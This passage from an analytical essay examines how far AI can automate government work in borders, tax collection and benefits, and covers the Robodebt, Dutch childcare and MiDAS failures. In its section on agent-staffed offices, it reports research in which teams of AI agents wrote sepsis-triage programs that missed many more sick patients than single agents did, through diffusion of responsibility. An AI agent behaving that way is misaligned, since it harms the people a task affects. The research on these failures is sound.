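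This does not show what a visitor intends to do. According to Tuckett, the Home Office's analysis concluded that electronic travel authorisations would probably do little to detect known threats and might make unknown ones harder to spot. Britain wants a "contactless" border, but when the inspectors reported it had not decided how much questioning would remain.

### Visas and asylum claims

Sorting visa applications is easier to automate than a border officer's work, because a visa office has more time and usually has a file to work from. Britain used a tool that labelled visa applicants green, amber or red, partly by nationality, and officials examined the red cases more closely. The Home Office dropped it in August 2020 after campaigners challenged it in court as discriminatory.

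In 2018, Canada began using a model trained on past decisions to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. In the simplest cases, the system can approve an applicant's eligibility by itself. An officer still checks for security and criminal concerns, and only an officer can refuse an application, which limits the harm to applicants. The main risk is that the system approves someone an officer would have questioned.

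Asylum claims are much harder. The caseworker has to decide whether a person's account is credible and what would happen if they returned home, often with few documents. If the state refuses someone, it may never learn whether they were persecuted, so developers have no reliable set of correct answers to test a model against. US immigration officials use software that looks for copied passages in asylum applications, but applications can match because the applicants shared a translator or lawyer as well as because of fraud.

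The Home Office tried using language models to read material for asylum cases rather than to decide them. One tool summarised asylum interviews and another searched for information about conditions in the claimant's country. In an evaluation published in 2025, the Home Office estimated that the summaries saved 23 minutes per case and the search tool saved 37. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview, and the Home Office removed these summaries from the trial.

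Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but omissions are a harder problem. If a summary leaves out the one sentence in which a claimant mentions a threat, a caseworker can find it only by reading the whole transcript, and then the summary has saved little time. Both tools count as assistance. The time they save helps an office with a large backlog, but the office still needs nearly as many people who can decide claims.

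### Watching the land between crossings

On the US border with Mexico, CBP uses solar-powered towers made by the defence company Anduril to detect people crossing the desert between official entry points. A tower's radar detects movement and points a camera at it, and software classifies the object as a person, an animal or a vehicle. If it looks like a person, the system alerts Border Patrol agents and keeps tracking it. Anduril said in 2024 that it had deployed 300 towers. The towers replace an agent who would otherwise watch a bank of screens, most of which show nothing for hours.

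Agents still have to go and find the people. If a tower camera detects a group 30 minutes from the nearest patrol, the group can walk two kilometres before agents arrive, perhaps into a town or out of view. Drones can follow the group but cannot detain anyone. They have also contributed less than their cost might suggest. The US homeland security department's inspector general credited large drones with fewer than 2% of apprehensions in the Tucson sector of Arizona in 2013. Today's drones are cheaper and have better software, so that share may well be higher now.

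People also have to maintain the equipment. NBC News, citing an internal memo, reported in 2024 that about 150 of the 500 cameras in an older tower network were out of order.

Detection hardly matters when a large crowd tries to cross at once. In 2026, many people tried to enter Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, from Morocco. Brunner described 48 hours of this as a stress test for the EU. According to Oslobođenje, the EU committed €115 million in emergency aid for stronger protection, faster returns and humanitarian help, and its border, police and asylum agencies increased their support.

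### Finding and removing people

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gives its officers a phone app called Mobile Fortify. The officer photographs someone, and the app searches government photographs for the face and returns a name and immigration details. The news outlet 404 Media, which revealed the app in 2025, reported that the app could search about 200 million images. London's police vans use far smaller watchlists, which makes a false match less likely there.

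In January 2026, 404 Media reported on court testimony about a handcuffed woman in Oregon whom officers had scanned twice. The app returned two different names, both wrong. One case can't establish the error rate, but here the second scan exposed the mistake. A greater danger is that an officer will trust the first result. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE had told the committee that it treated a match as definitive and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. If so, officers using the app no longer act as a check on its errors.

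ICE also pays the software company Palantir to build ImmigrationOS under a $30 million contract from 2025. The system is meant to help officials choose whom to pursue, follow each case and record who has left the country. Much of this work is joining and sorting records, which software does well when the records are accurate.

While ICE was buying these tools, it roughly doubled its force. The homeland security department said in January 2026 that it had hired 12,000 officers and agents in less than a year, bringing the total to 22,000. ICE was then detaining about 70,000 people. The government wanted many more removals, so the software may still have saved labour even though the force grew. But faster searches lead to more detentions and removals, which require guards, drivers, medical staff and flight crews, and detention centres need staff day and night. Whatever software it uses, ICE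 also cannot remove a person unless another country agrees to accept them.

The US government has therefore also tried to pressure immigrants to leave on their own. In April 2025, according to the Associated Press, it listed more than 6,000 living immigrants as dead in a Social Security database, which would stop them from working legally or receiving benefits. This required neither arrests nor advanced AI. But immigrants who had savings or could find cash work could still stay, and ICE would have to send officers to find them.

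## Tax collection

Cash is also a problem for tax offices. Suppose a nurse and a café owner earn the same amount. The hospital reports the nurse's pay to the tax office, but only the café owner knows how much cash the café took in. Governments automated most of the taxation of people like the nurse years ago, with little or no AI, but checking the café owner's figures still takes an auditor.

Each step of tax collection is much easier to automate when someone other than the taxpayer reports the income.

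| Step | Income that employers and banks report | Cash, hidden or disputed income |
|---|---|---|
| Registering taxpayers | Software assigns numbers from population and company registers | Officials look for businesses that never registered |
| Withholding | The employer deducts tax from each payslip | Only the taxpayer can set the tax aside |
| Matching | Software compares the return with the reports | There is little to compare it with |
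| Choosing whom to audit | Seldom necessary | A model ranks returns and an official chooses |
| Auditing | A letter about the mismatch | An auditor reads the books, visits and asks questions |
| Hearing disputes | Mostly corrections to a record | A judge or appeals officer weighs the evidence |
| Seizing money | An order to the taxpayer's bank | An officer has to find the money or property |

### Withholding and pre-filled returns

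Under withholding, an employer such as a hospital deducts income tax from a nurse's wages before paying her and sends the tax to the state. The nurse never holds the money, so she cannot fail to hand it over. The calculation needs only a table of rates. Withholding saves the state a lot of staff, partly because employers do the work at their own expense. The state then depends on employers to cooperate, but it can easily notice when a hospital stops sending the tax.

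At the end of the year, employers, banks and pension funds report what they paid each person, using the person's tax number. Software can compare these reports with the person's tax return. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) runs such a program and may propose a correction when the figures differ. The program brought in $3.9 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026).

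A state that receives income reports from third parties can fill in the tax return itself. Denmark's tax agency has done so since the late 1980s. Each spring it gives taxpayers a statement calculated from the reports, and most people can accept it by doing nothing. In an experiment published in 2011, Kleven and colleagues worked with the agency to audit a random half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers. They found almost no evasion on income that third parties had reported, but substantial evasion on income that taxpayers reported themselves. Danes seem to pay largely because the tax agency already has a record of their income.

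Pre-filled tax returns are now normal in many countries, according to the OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveys more than 50 tax administrations. Most of them can fully pre-fill the returns of many individual taxpayers, according to the news site RegFollower. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) notes that AI was not a significant factor around 2015 and that the first international survey did not ask about it. By 2023, 69% of the administrations surveyed used AI, most often to detect evasion and fraud, and another 24% planned to use it, according to RegFollower. *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations* (Stenbøg, 2026) also lists risk assessment, virtual assistants and help with officials' decisions.

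### Electronic invoices

Value-added tax (VAT) is harder to pre-fill than income tax because it depends on every sale a business makes. The business charges VAT on its sales, deducts the VAT it paid on its purchases, and owes the difference. It can cheat by hiding a sale or inventing a purchase.

Since 2019, Italy has required most businesses to send their invoices through a state exchange. The seller uploads a file in a fixed format, and the exchange checks it and delivers it to the customer. An invoice that bypasses the exchange has no legal standing, so a business customer who wants to deduct the VAT has a reason to insist that the seller use it. The tax office gets a copy of every invoice and can use simple arithmetic to check a VAT return or draft one. RegFollower reports that systems of this kind let close to 40% of tax administrations pre-fill VAT returns and about a quarter pre-fill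 corporate income tax returns.

AI can help a tax office search all this data for suspicious patterns. An OECD official said that some tax authorities had cut the time they spent tracking VAT non-compliance from nine months to three (Bloomberg Government, *AI Slashes VAT Non-Compliance Tracking Time, OECD Official Says*, 2026). That would save a lot of labour, but it does not measure how much more tax they found.

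Electronic invoices do not help tax collectors detect a café's unrecorded cash sales. Two firms can also invoice each other for goods that do not exist. Their records will match, so an inspector may have to visit the warehouse to discover that the goods are not there.

### Can AI prepare a tax return?

Pre-filling works less well for people with unusual deductions, several sources of income or a small business. A language model could ask these people questions and calculate their tax. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models calculate US returns when given all the information they need. The best model got fewer than a third of the returns right. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on returns from the same benchmark.

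| Method | Model | Returns fully right | Individual entries right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40% | 83.6% |
| | GPT-6 | 38% | 83.2% |
| | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 6% | 64.5% |
| Model with web search | GPT-6 | 66% | 88.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 89.0% |
| Program written and debugged by the model | GPT-6 | 100% | 100% |
| | Kimi K3 | 95% | 98.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 99.0% |

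*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests work closer to an accountant's job. An agent must fill in a return and ask a simulated taxpayer for any missing facts. Claude Opus 5.5 got every key entry right in 64.0% of the 55 cases, the best result of nine models. Claude Fable 5.1 got the final outcome right in 81.8%, so some of its cases reached the correct result despite a mistake elsewhere in the return.

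A return with 89% of its entries right can still be useless, because each entry feeds into others. A mistake in total income, for example, can change which deductions the taxpayer qualifies for and therefore the tax due. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) points out that a taxpayer who reports too much income overpays, while one who reports too little may face penalties and interest. Americans file roughly 140 million individual returns each year. If a model got 66% of them right, about 48 million would be wrong. Most real returns are simpler than the test cases, so the actual number would probably be lower, but still far too high for a tax office to correct by hand.

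The last three rows of the table suggest that AI does better when it writes a program to calculate tax returns than when it calculates each return itself. Han and colleagues had the model translate the tax forms and their instructions into a program. They ran the program on sample returns with known answers, and the model corrected the code where the results differed. The final program then calculated returns that the model had not seen. Kimi K3 was very poor at calculating returns itself, but its program did as well as Claude Opus 5.5's.

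Once written, such a program is ordinary software that runs cheaply without AI and gives identical taxpayers the same result. A state may therefore need a capable model only when the tax rules change.

A mistake in the program affects everyone in the same position. GPT-5.5's program for the 2024 tax year had one wrong line, which calculates the refund, so it failed on every return with a refund due. Testing will not catch every mistake, because the test returns covered only about 73% of the possible paths through the forms. Han and colleagues also found an error in the human-written reference program, which gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit instead of $200,000.

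### How a risk score selects people for audit

Software can check the nurse's return against her employer's report, but a tax office has to decide whether auditing the café owner is worth an auditor's time. To help with this, a model learns from the results of past audits which features of a return tended to go with unpaid tax, such as unusually high expenses for a business of that type. It then gives new returns a risk score, and auditors start with the highest scores. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes this arrangement at the IRS. In most cases the AI provides a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to pursue it, so this use counts as assistance.

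Risk scores work better for finding unpaid tax than for finding terrorists because underpaying tax is common. They can also improve on officials' choices of whom to audit. Battaglini and colleagues used data from past audits of Italian sole traders to estimate that replacing the least productive tenth with audits chosen by a model would detect up to 38% more evasion. They did not test this in a field trial.

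In May 2025, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS, found that the models the IRS uses to select audits had led to many that changed nothing, according to the blog Don't Mess With Taxes. TIGTA recommended that the IRS make better use of audit results in the models. But past audits mostly cover people whom officials already suspected, so they may give a model little information about anyone else. Random audits would fill that gap, but officials would spend many hours auditing honest taxpayers.

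Reducing fruitless audits can also make selection less fair. The IRS does not record race, but Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated in 2023 that it audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The gap came mainly from audits of people who claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers. In their simulations, selecting the returns with the most unpaid tax did not lead to more audits of Black taxpayers, but minimising the share of audits that found nothing tended to do so. A more accurate model would therefore not remove the bias if the tax office used it to predict whether an audit would find unpaid tax rather than how much.

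### Audits and disputes

An auditor who visits a café can compare its purchases of coffee and milk with its reported sales, count the customers and question the staff. AI can do the comparison if the suppliers' records exist, but they may not if the owner pays in cash. The International Growth Centre's *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration* (2026) notes that tax authorities in developing countries face severe informational barriers, which better software alone will not remove.

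Hidden ownership causes a similar problem. Someone may own a building through a partnership that belongs to a company in another country. AI can quickly follow this chain through records the state already has, but if the foreign register is closed, officials need a treaty, an informant or a court order to go further. An expensive model would help most in cases with many documents, such as the audit of a large partnership, although the partnership's accountants can use one too.

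IRS auditors already use generative AI to draft document requests and audit reports for them to review, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. In this role, AI still assists auditors rather than replacing them. On the invented audit worksheets described earlier, the best model got 69% fully right on one run, which is accurate enough for a first draft but not for issuing a tax bill.

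In some disputes the facts are clear but the amount isn't. Two honest experts may value a family company at $5 million and $8 million. A more capable AI would only add a third opinion, and someone with the authority to decide would still have to choose a figure. The OECD's *AI in Government* describes tax systems that automate routine issues and leave complex disputes and appeals to experts. A government could let software decide those cases too, but it would have to either accept more mistakes or make appeals difficult, as some governments did for people wrongly told to repay benefits.

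### Taking the money

Once a tax office has established a debt, it can often collect the money without sending anyone. In the United States, the IRS can order a bank to freeze the money in a debtor's account and hand it over after 21 days. A bank that refuses can itself become liable for the money. Software can easily send these orders, and where a few large banks hold most accounts, the state needs only a few firms to comply.

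Britain's tax office must visit debtors in person before it takes money from their accounts this way, and must leave them at least £5,000. The visit is a legal safeguard, so a government could remove the official from this step by changing the law.

The order is useless if the tax office doesn't know where the money is. The office still has to send an officer to seize cash in a safe or a car in a garage, and it needs another government's help to reach an account abroad.

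### The IRS after the cuts of 2025

The United States has in effect tested how far a tax office can manage with fewer people by cutting staff at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS had about 102,000 staff before the 2025 filing season and about 74,000 before the 2026 one, according to the *Objectives Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS. The cuts removed 33% of revenue agents, who carry out audits (TIGTA, 2026).

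TIGTA (2025) reported that Treasury leaders expected AI to help make up for the lost staff and improve tax collection. The Treasury secretary also said it would relieve the call centres, according to Axios' *IRS staffing crunch could slow tax refunds, watchdog report says* (2026). But of the 126 uses of AI that GAO counted at the IRS in June 2025, 77 were still in development. In the staff cuts, the main research unit also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI, and a technology team stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects.

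The agency's automated systems nevertheless handled the 2026 filing season well. The figures below come from the Taxpayer Advocate Service and Taxgirl.

| | Before or early in the cuts | After |
|---|---|---|
| Individual returns processed in the filing season | 138.1 million (2025) | 138.6 million (2026) |
| Collection revenue, fiscal year | $82.1 billion (2024) | $81.8 billion (2025) |
| Audit revenue, fiscal year | $10.0 billion (2024) | $6.5 billion (2025) |
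| Audit and collection staff | 27,217 (end of fiscal 2024) | 17,517 (January 2026) |
| Partnership audits started, fiscal year | 2,285 (2024) | 1,589 (2025) |

About 98% of the returns arrived electronically, and the Taxpayer Advocate Service writes that automation alone processed the significant majority. Automation fully replaced staff in processing those returns, mostly through electronic filing, direct deposit and years of improvements to older systems. The result is less impressive because the agency's headcount is in line with historical levels, although it lost many experienced staff very quickly, according to Heckman (2026), in *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities*.

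The system suspended more than 14 million returns, about one in ten, including 2.6 million for suspected identity theft. Most suspensions caused no significant delay, but 1.1 million taxpayers got their refunds late. Taxpayers whose returns were suspended for suspected identity theft had to prove their identity to release them, and only 19% of the 2.4 million calls to the identity verification line reached an employee. On the line for people who could not pay their tax bills, 31% of calls were answered, after an average wait of 45 minutes. Even when software sends the notices, many recipients will want to talk to someone.

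Chatbots and voice bots handled some of the work. GAO reports that people used them nearly 25 million times in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before. It is hard to say how much they helped. Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, reports that TIGTA found the data on their performance unreliable. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, warns that incorrect answers from the bots could lead people to file incorrect returns.

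The IRS soon started hiring again. It received special authority to recruit 8,000 people quickly and moved technology and personnel staff with no tax experience to processing returns, according to NOTUS's *2026 Tax Season ‘Largely Successful’ Despite DOGE Cuts, Watchdog Finds*.

Automated notices are one reason collection revenue held up. The IRS had paused many of them during the pandemic and restarted several in February 2024. The phone-based collection unit brought in $4.9 million per employee in 2025, 88% more than the year before. TIGTA cautions against treating this as a gain in productivity, because the notices had already raised revenue and the staff count came from the end of the year, after most of the cuts.

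Audit revenue fell by 35%. The cuts caused only part of the decline in auditing. Partnership audits had already fallen from 6,709 in 2023 because of a reorganisation and training delays. But officials in the small-business division paused new audits from March 2025 because they did not know what staff they would have. Audits can take years to finish, so the full effect on revenue is probably still to come.

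Auditors matter because the state doesn't know about most unpaid tax. The IRS estimates that Americans failed to pay $696 billion on time for 2022. They did not report $539 billion of this on their returns, and they reported but did not pay another $94 billion. Automated notices work well for collecting the $94 billion, but someone has to find most of the rest before the state can collect it.

AI could help choose which tax returns to audit, but it depends on human auditors. Officials told GAO that fewer audits would leave the tax agency with too little data to train its selection models reliably. They also said the agency might never use one model for ranking returns, because there may be nobody left to do the audits.

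## Benefits, permits and other office administration

A benefits office does much the same work as a tax office, but its mistakes mostly affect people with little money to fall back on. When a cleaner quits her job and applies for unemployment benefit, a caseworker has to take her application, check her documents, apply the rules, use discretion where the rules allow it, explain the decision and handle any appeal. Permits and licences go through the same steps, usually with less discretion.

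| Step | In the cleaner's case | What software does now | How far it replaces people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | She fills in a form and uploads payslips | Online forms; models that read scans and letters | Full replacement for standard forms |
| Checking documents | Do the payslips match her employer's reports? | Record matching; models that extract dates and amounts | Full replacement where a record exists, otherwise assistance |
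| Applying the rule | Did she work long enough to qualify, and for how much? | Ordinary programs | Full replacement where the law allows it |
| Discretion | Did she have a good reason to quit? | Models summarise the file or draft an opinion | Assistance |
| Explaining | A letter with the decision and the reasons | Templates; models that draft letters | Full replacement for standard letters |
| Appeals | She tells a referee that the office was wrong | Models summarise hearings and draft rulings | Assistance |

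For decades, governments have used ordinary software to apply rules, and where the records are good it can handle the whole claim. Since 2019, Estonia has used its population register to offer family benefits to new parents, who only have to accept. German law allows fully automated administrative decisions only where a specific law permits them and an official would have no discretion.

Language models have mainly changed the steps before and after a program applies the rule. Older software needed the cleaner to put each fact in the right box, but a model can read a badly scanned payslip or a handwritten letter. It can also write to her in her own language to explain the decision. That explanation is trustworthy if it is based on the rule that the program applied. If a model made the decision, the reasons it gives may sound plausible but have been made up afterwards.

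Reading a payslip doesn't establish that it is genuine, and image models have made convincing forgeries easy to make. An office that can look up the employer's own reports doesn't need to judge whether the image is real. Other offices have to detect forgeries made with whatever AI the forgers use.

Decisions that require discretion are harder to automate. Many unemployment schemes refuse or delay benefits if someone quits without good cause. If the cleaner says she quit because her supervisor harassed her, someone has to decide whether to believe her and whether the harassment was serious enough. A model can write a reasonable decision, but, as with asylum claims, nobody has a set of right answers to test it against, and its decision may depend on how she tells her story. Officials can also use discretion to quietly soften a harsh policy, which helps claimants but may give a ruler a reason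 to remove that discretion.

In 2024, Nevada hired Google to build a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals from transcripts of the hearings, for a human referee to review. The tool could save referees hours of writing. But an appeal is supposed to catch the unemployment office's mistakes, so the tool would do more harm than good if referees stopped reading the transcripts.

An AI agent could in principle handle a routine claim from application form to decision letter. But in the office-jobs test by Li and colleagues, the best model got fewer than half of the jobs right on all 20 runs. This is a good reason to use language models for single steps and have an ordinary program apply the rules.

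### The Alan Turing Institute's estimate

*AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024) tried to estimate how much of this work the British government could automate. The team, based at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, listed 377 central government services. It estimated that these services handle about 965 million transactions a year, more than 600 million of which are checks on whether a vehicle is taxed. The team concentrated on 201 services that require an official decision, which together handle 143 million transactions a year.

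For each service, a researcher read the web page and guidance, followed the application as a citizen would, and used a standard list of 193 tasks to infer what officials must do to process it. The team classed each task as routine or non-routine, and counted a service as highly automatable if at least 75% of its tasks were routine. By this measure, 84% of the 143 million transactions were highly automatable.

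The score does not account for how long each task takes. If a service consists of six filing and checking tasks and two interviews, it scores 75% even if the interviews take nearly all of the staff's time. The team did the scoring as a desk exercise, without involving the offices concerned, and did not know how much of the offices' work software already did. The 84% therefore describes how repetitive the work looks from outside, and nobody had tested whether AI could do it.

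The differences between services are probably more reliable than the total. All the services of the two driving agencies passed the threshold, while benefits, childcare and national security were among the least automatable topics. Straub and colleagues looked at 20 services with lower scores and judged that generative AI had medium potential to help with 14 of them and high potential to help with one. They found that services come and go quickly, so they advise governments to automate general procedures rather than individual services.

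The study's best-known calculation is that saving one minute on each highly automatable transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year. That is only about a quarter of one per cent of the work of Britain's 500,000 civil servants. Saving an hour on each would free 60 times as much, but the study did not measure how long officials spend on a transaction.

Trials in government since then have mostly tested AI as an office assistant. In late 2024, about 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot, which drafts and summarises documents, and reported that it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. In a separate trial at the Department for Business and Trade, staff wrote summaries and emails faster, but their spreadsheet analysis was slower and worse, and the evaluators found no robust evidence that the time saved had raised productivity. The Home Office's trial of asylum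 tools was closer to casework, but people still made every decision.

### Tests of realistic office work

The models do much better on *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from the work of experienced professionals. Each task takes a professional seven hours on average and ends in a document such as a report or spreadsheet. Other professionals compare the model's version with a human expert's, without being told which is which. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the test covers 44 occupations, five of which represent government: compliance officers, social workers, administrative services managers, recreation workers and police supervisors.

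In 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert on 47.6% of the tasks. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* notes that government was one of the model's strongest sectors. OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model with such a score could still be a poor caseworker. The test leaves out tasks that involve personal data, specialised office software or talking to other people, which make up most of a caseworker's day. The instructions also contain everything the model needs. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their usual length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. An office has even less information when a claimant sends a confused letter and half of the required documents. The results for government also rest on only 25 tasks, five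 per occupation, out of the 220 used for the main comparison.

A model can also win a comparison with a report that is clearer but contains a serious mistake, such as a wrong decision. Human graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. Other experts reviewed the GPT-5 documents that had lost their comparisons and rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic. Only about 3% of the losing documents were catastrophic, which includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud, but a benefits office handles enough cases for that to matter.

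Checking time limits how much labour such a model can save. On average, the professionals took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt. If an expert reviews every attempt and redoes any that aren't good enough, the average time per task is about 109 + 404 × (1 − *w*) minutes, where *w* is the share of attempts that are good enough. This leaves out the model's own working time, which is short enough to ignore.

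With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, a task takes about 355 minutes, a saving of only 12%. If 84.9% of attempts are good enough, it takes about 170 minutes, so one expert could do the work of two. Even if the model never failed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each task, more than a quarter of the original time. Reviewers would probably get faster with practice, but to save much more time, an office has to stop checking every case.

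Models are also getting better at using office software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and takes about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Agents that click through the same screens as a clerk could help offices whose old programs have no other way to exchange data. But 72.6% is far too low for an agent that changes people's records unsupervised.

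### Offices staffed by agents

A large benefits office divides each claim among several people, and a government could likewise give intake, checking and decisions to different AI agents. Teams of agents may get more done than a single agent, but Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that they can also behave less safely, in *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*.

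In the most detailed test, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between saving lives and saving money. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that used the same model.

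With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. In a second test, the agents built a news recommender that had to choose between attracting readers and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap in that test, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. An office therefore can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or by testing the team on a different task.

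Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent in a team kept to its own part of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, to notice that it would miss sick patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis test, but much less in the news test.

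Having the agents review each other's work was not a reliable remedy, even when they were told to look for safety problems, and neither was telling every agent to take personal responsibility for the whole system. It worked much better to put one agent in charge of safety, with the authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start.

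The study used only Claude models, and its agents wrote software and consulting proposals rather than deciding benefit claims. But the same failure could happen in a benefits office. An agent that compares addresses might detect that it is rejecting everyone from a new housing estate because the register is out of date, yet continue because another agent is responsible for the register. A safety agent could stop this. Depending on its instructions, it might also stop an unlawful order, so a ruler who wants obedience could prefer an office without a safety agent.

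### Plans to replace officials

In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that 50% of federal government sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years, "for autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the technology. Two government bodies have since set a target of 75%, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE government bodies target 75% AI agent deployment*.

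The work since then has mostly been preparation. The cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, Dubai Media Office reports. In August, more than 100 officials attended a workshop that one of them described as the operational start of the project (ANI, *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026). In November, 17 partners joined the project (The National, *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join*, 2026). They include Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud, and will work through FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents (Faisal, *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, 2026). The government will therefore depend partly on foreign companies.

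None of these steps involves an agent taking over a service. A ministry could also meet the target by counting a service as converted once an agent drafts its letters, and ministers have a reason to count generously. Training 80,000 employees to work with agents suggests the government expects to keep many of them, which points to assistance or supervised replacement.

Russia's minister for digital development, Maksut Shadayev, whose job is to promote digital technology, has said that AI could replace about half of the country's officials. His claim is about what is possible, but it is bolder than the Emirates' target. Even if software takes over half of every official's tasks, a ministry can dismiss half of its officials only by combining the remaining tasks into whole jobs.

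In the United States, cuts to the federal workforce came before the automation. In early 2025, an official told The Washington Post that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, ultimately aimed to replace "the human workforce with machines" (recounted in Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*). The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly 300,000 that year, mostly because people resigned or retired. In September, *AI in Government*, by the same writers, found that DOGE had saved little money and produced few successful examples of automation.

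One of DOGE's tools looked for contracts that the veterans' department could cancel. ProPublica reported that the tool read only the beginning of each contract and valued about 1,100 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Another tool was meant to help eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules, which would reduce the need for officials by leaving them fewer rules to apply.

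Schneier and Sanders are more worried about what would happen if the replacement worked. A president's orders often have no real effect until officials change what they do, which is slow because there are many officials and they have long careers. If AI made the decisions, a president could redirect a welfare programme to favour one group by changing a single instruction. They accept that the same speed could help an elected government keep its promises. A government can get this speed without advanced AI, as Australia did.

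### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Entitlement depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. If someone did not provide payslips, the software calculated their entitlement as if they had earned the same amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The year's earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of unreported income in every fortnight on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

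Before the scheme, officials usually checked such discrepancies with employers. Robodebt removed most of these checks and left people to prove they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 430,000 people. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

The harm came from a bad rule rather than the technology, and the lack of review allowed the harm to spread. The software did what its designers intended, and a spreadsheet could have done the same calculation. A more capable AI might have pointed out that averaging was wrong, but people did that too. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, and from 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled against debts calculated this way. The department did not challenge those rulings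 in court, but it kept using the method.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Human review did not prevent a disaster at the Dutch tax authority. From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score claims for childcare benefits, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring claims. Not having Dutch citizenship raised a person's score. Amnesty International found that officials received no explanation of why the system had flagged someone, so they had little basis for disagreeing.

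A family could then lose the whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as missing a signature or not paying part of the parents' own contribution. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The country's highest administrative court upheld this all-or-nothing approach until 2019. The scandal affected tens of thousands of families, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

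The discriminatory model helped decide whom officials investigated, but the rule ruined the families. A perfectly accurate model would still have found parents with missing signatures, and the authority would have demanded the same amounts from them. Officials and judges could review decisions at every stage, but for years they applied the same rule.

### Michigan's fraud system

From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud by comparing claimants' statements with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it sometimes spread a person's wages evenly over a period in which they had worked only part of the time. If it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not answer within ten days, the system could rule that they had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the amount in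 question, plus interest, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

This was full replacement with ordinary software available in 2013. The state later reviewed 22,427 of the decisions made without human involvement and found that 93% were wrong. In another group of cases, where staff had played some part, 44% were wrong.

Weak technology, a bad rule and a lack of review all contributed to the false accusations. A mismatch between two records can't prove that someone intended to deceive, and the agency's rule treated a failure to respond as guilt. Human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but the rate was still very high, perhaps because the staff worked with the same poor evidence. The state eventually agreed to a $20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused.

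### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam knew about the childcare scandal and tried to do better with SlimmeCheck, one of the systems that Sania and colleagues compared. SlimmeCheck scored welfare applications to suggest which ones staff should investigate. The city left nationality and gender out of the model's inputs, consulted outside experts and tested the results for bias before using them.

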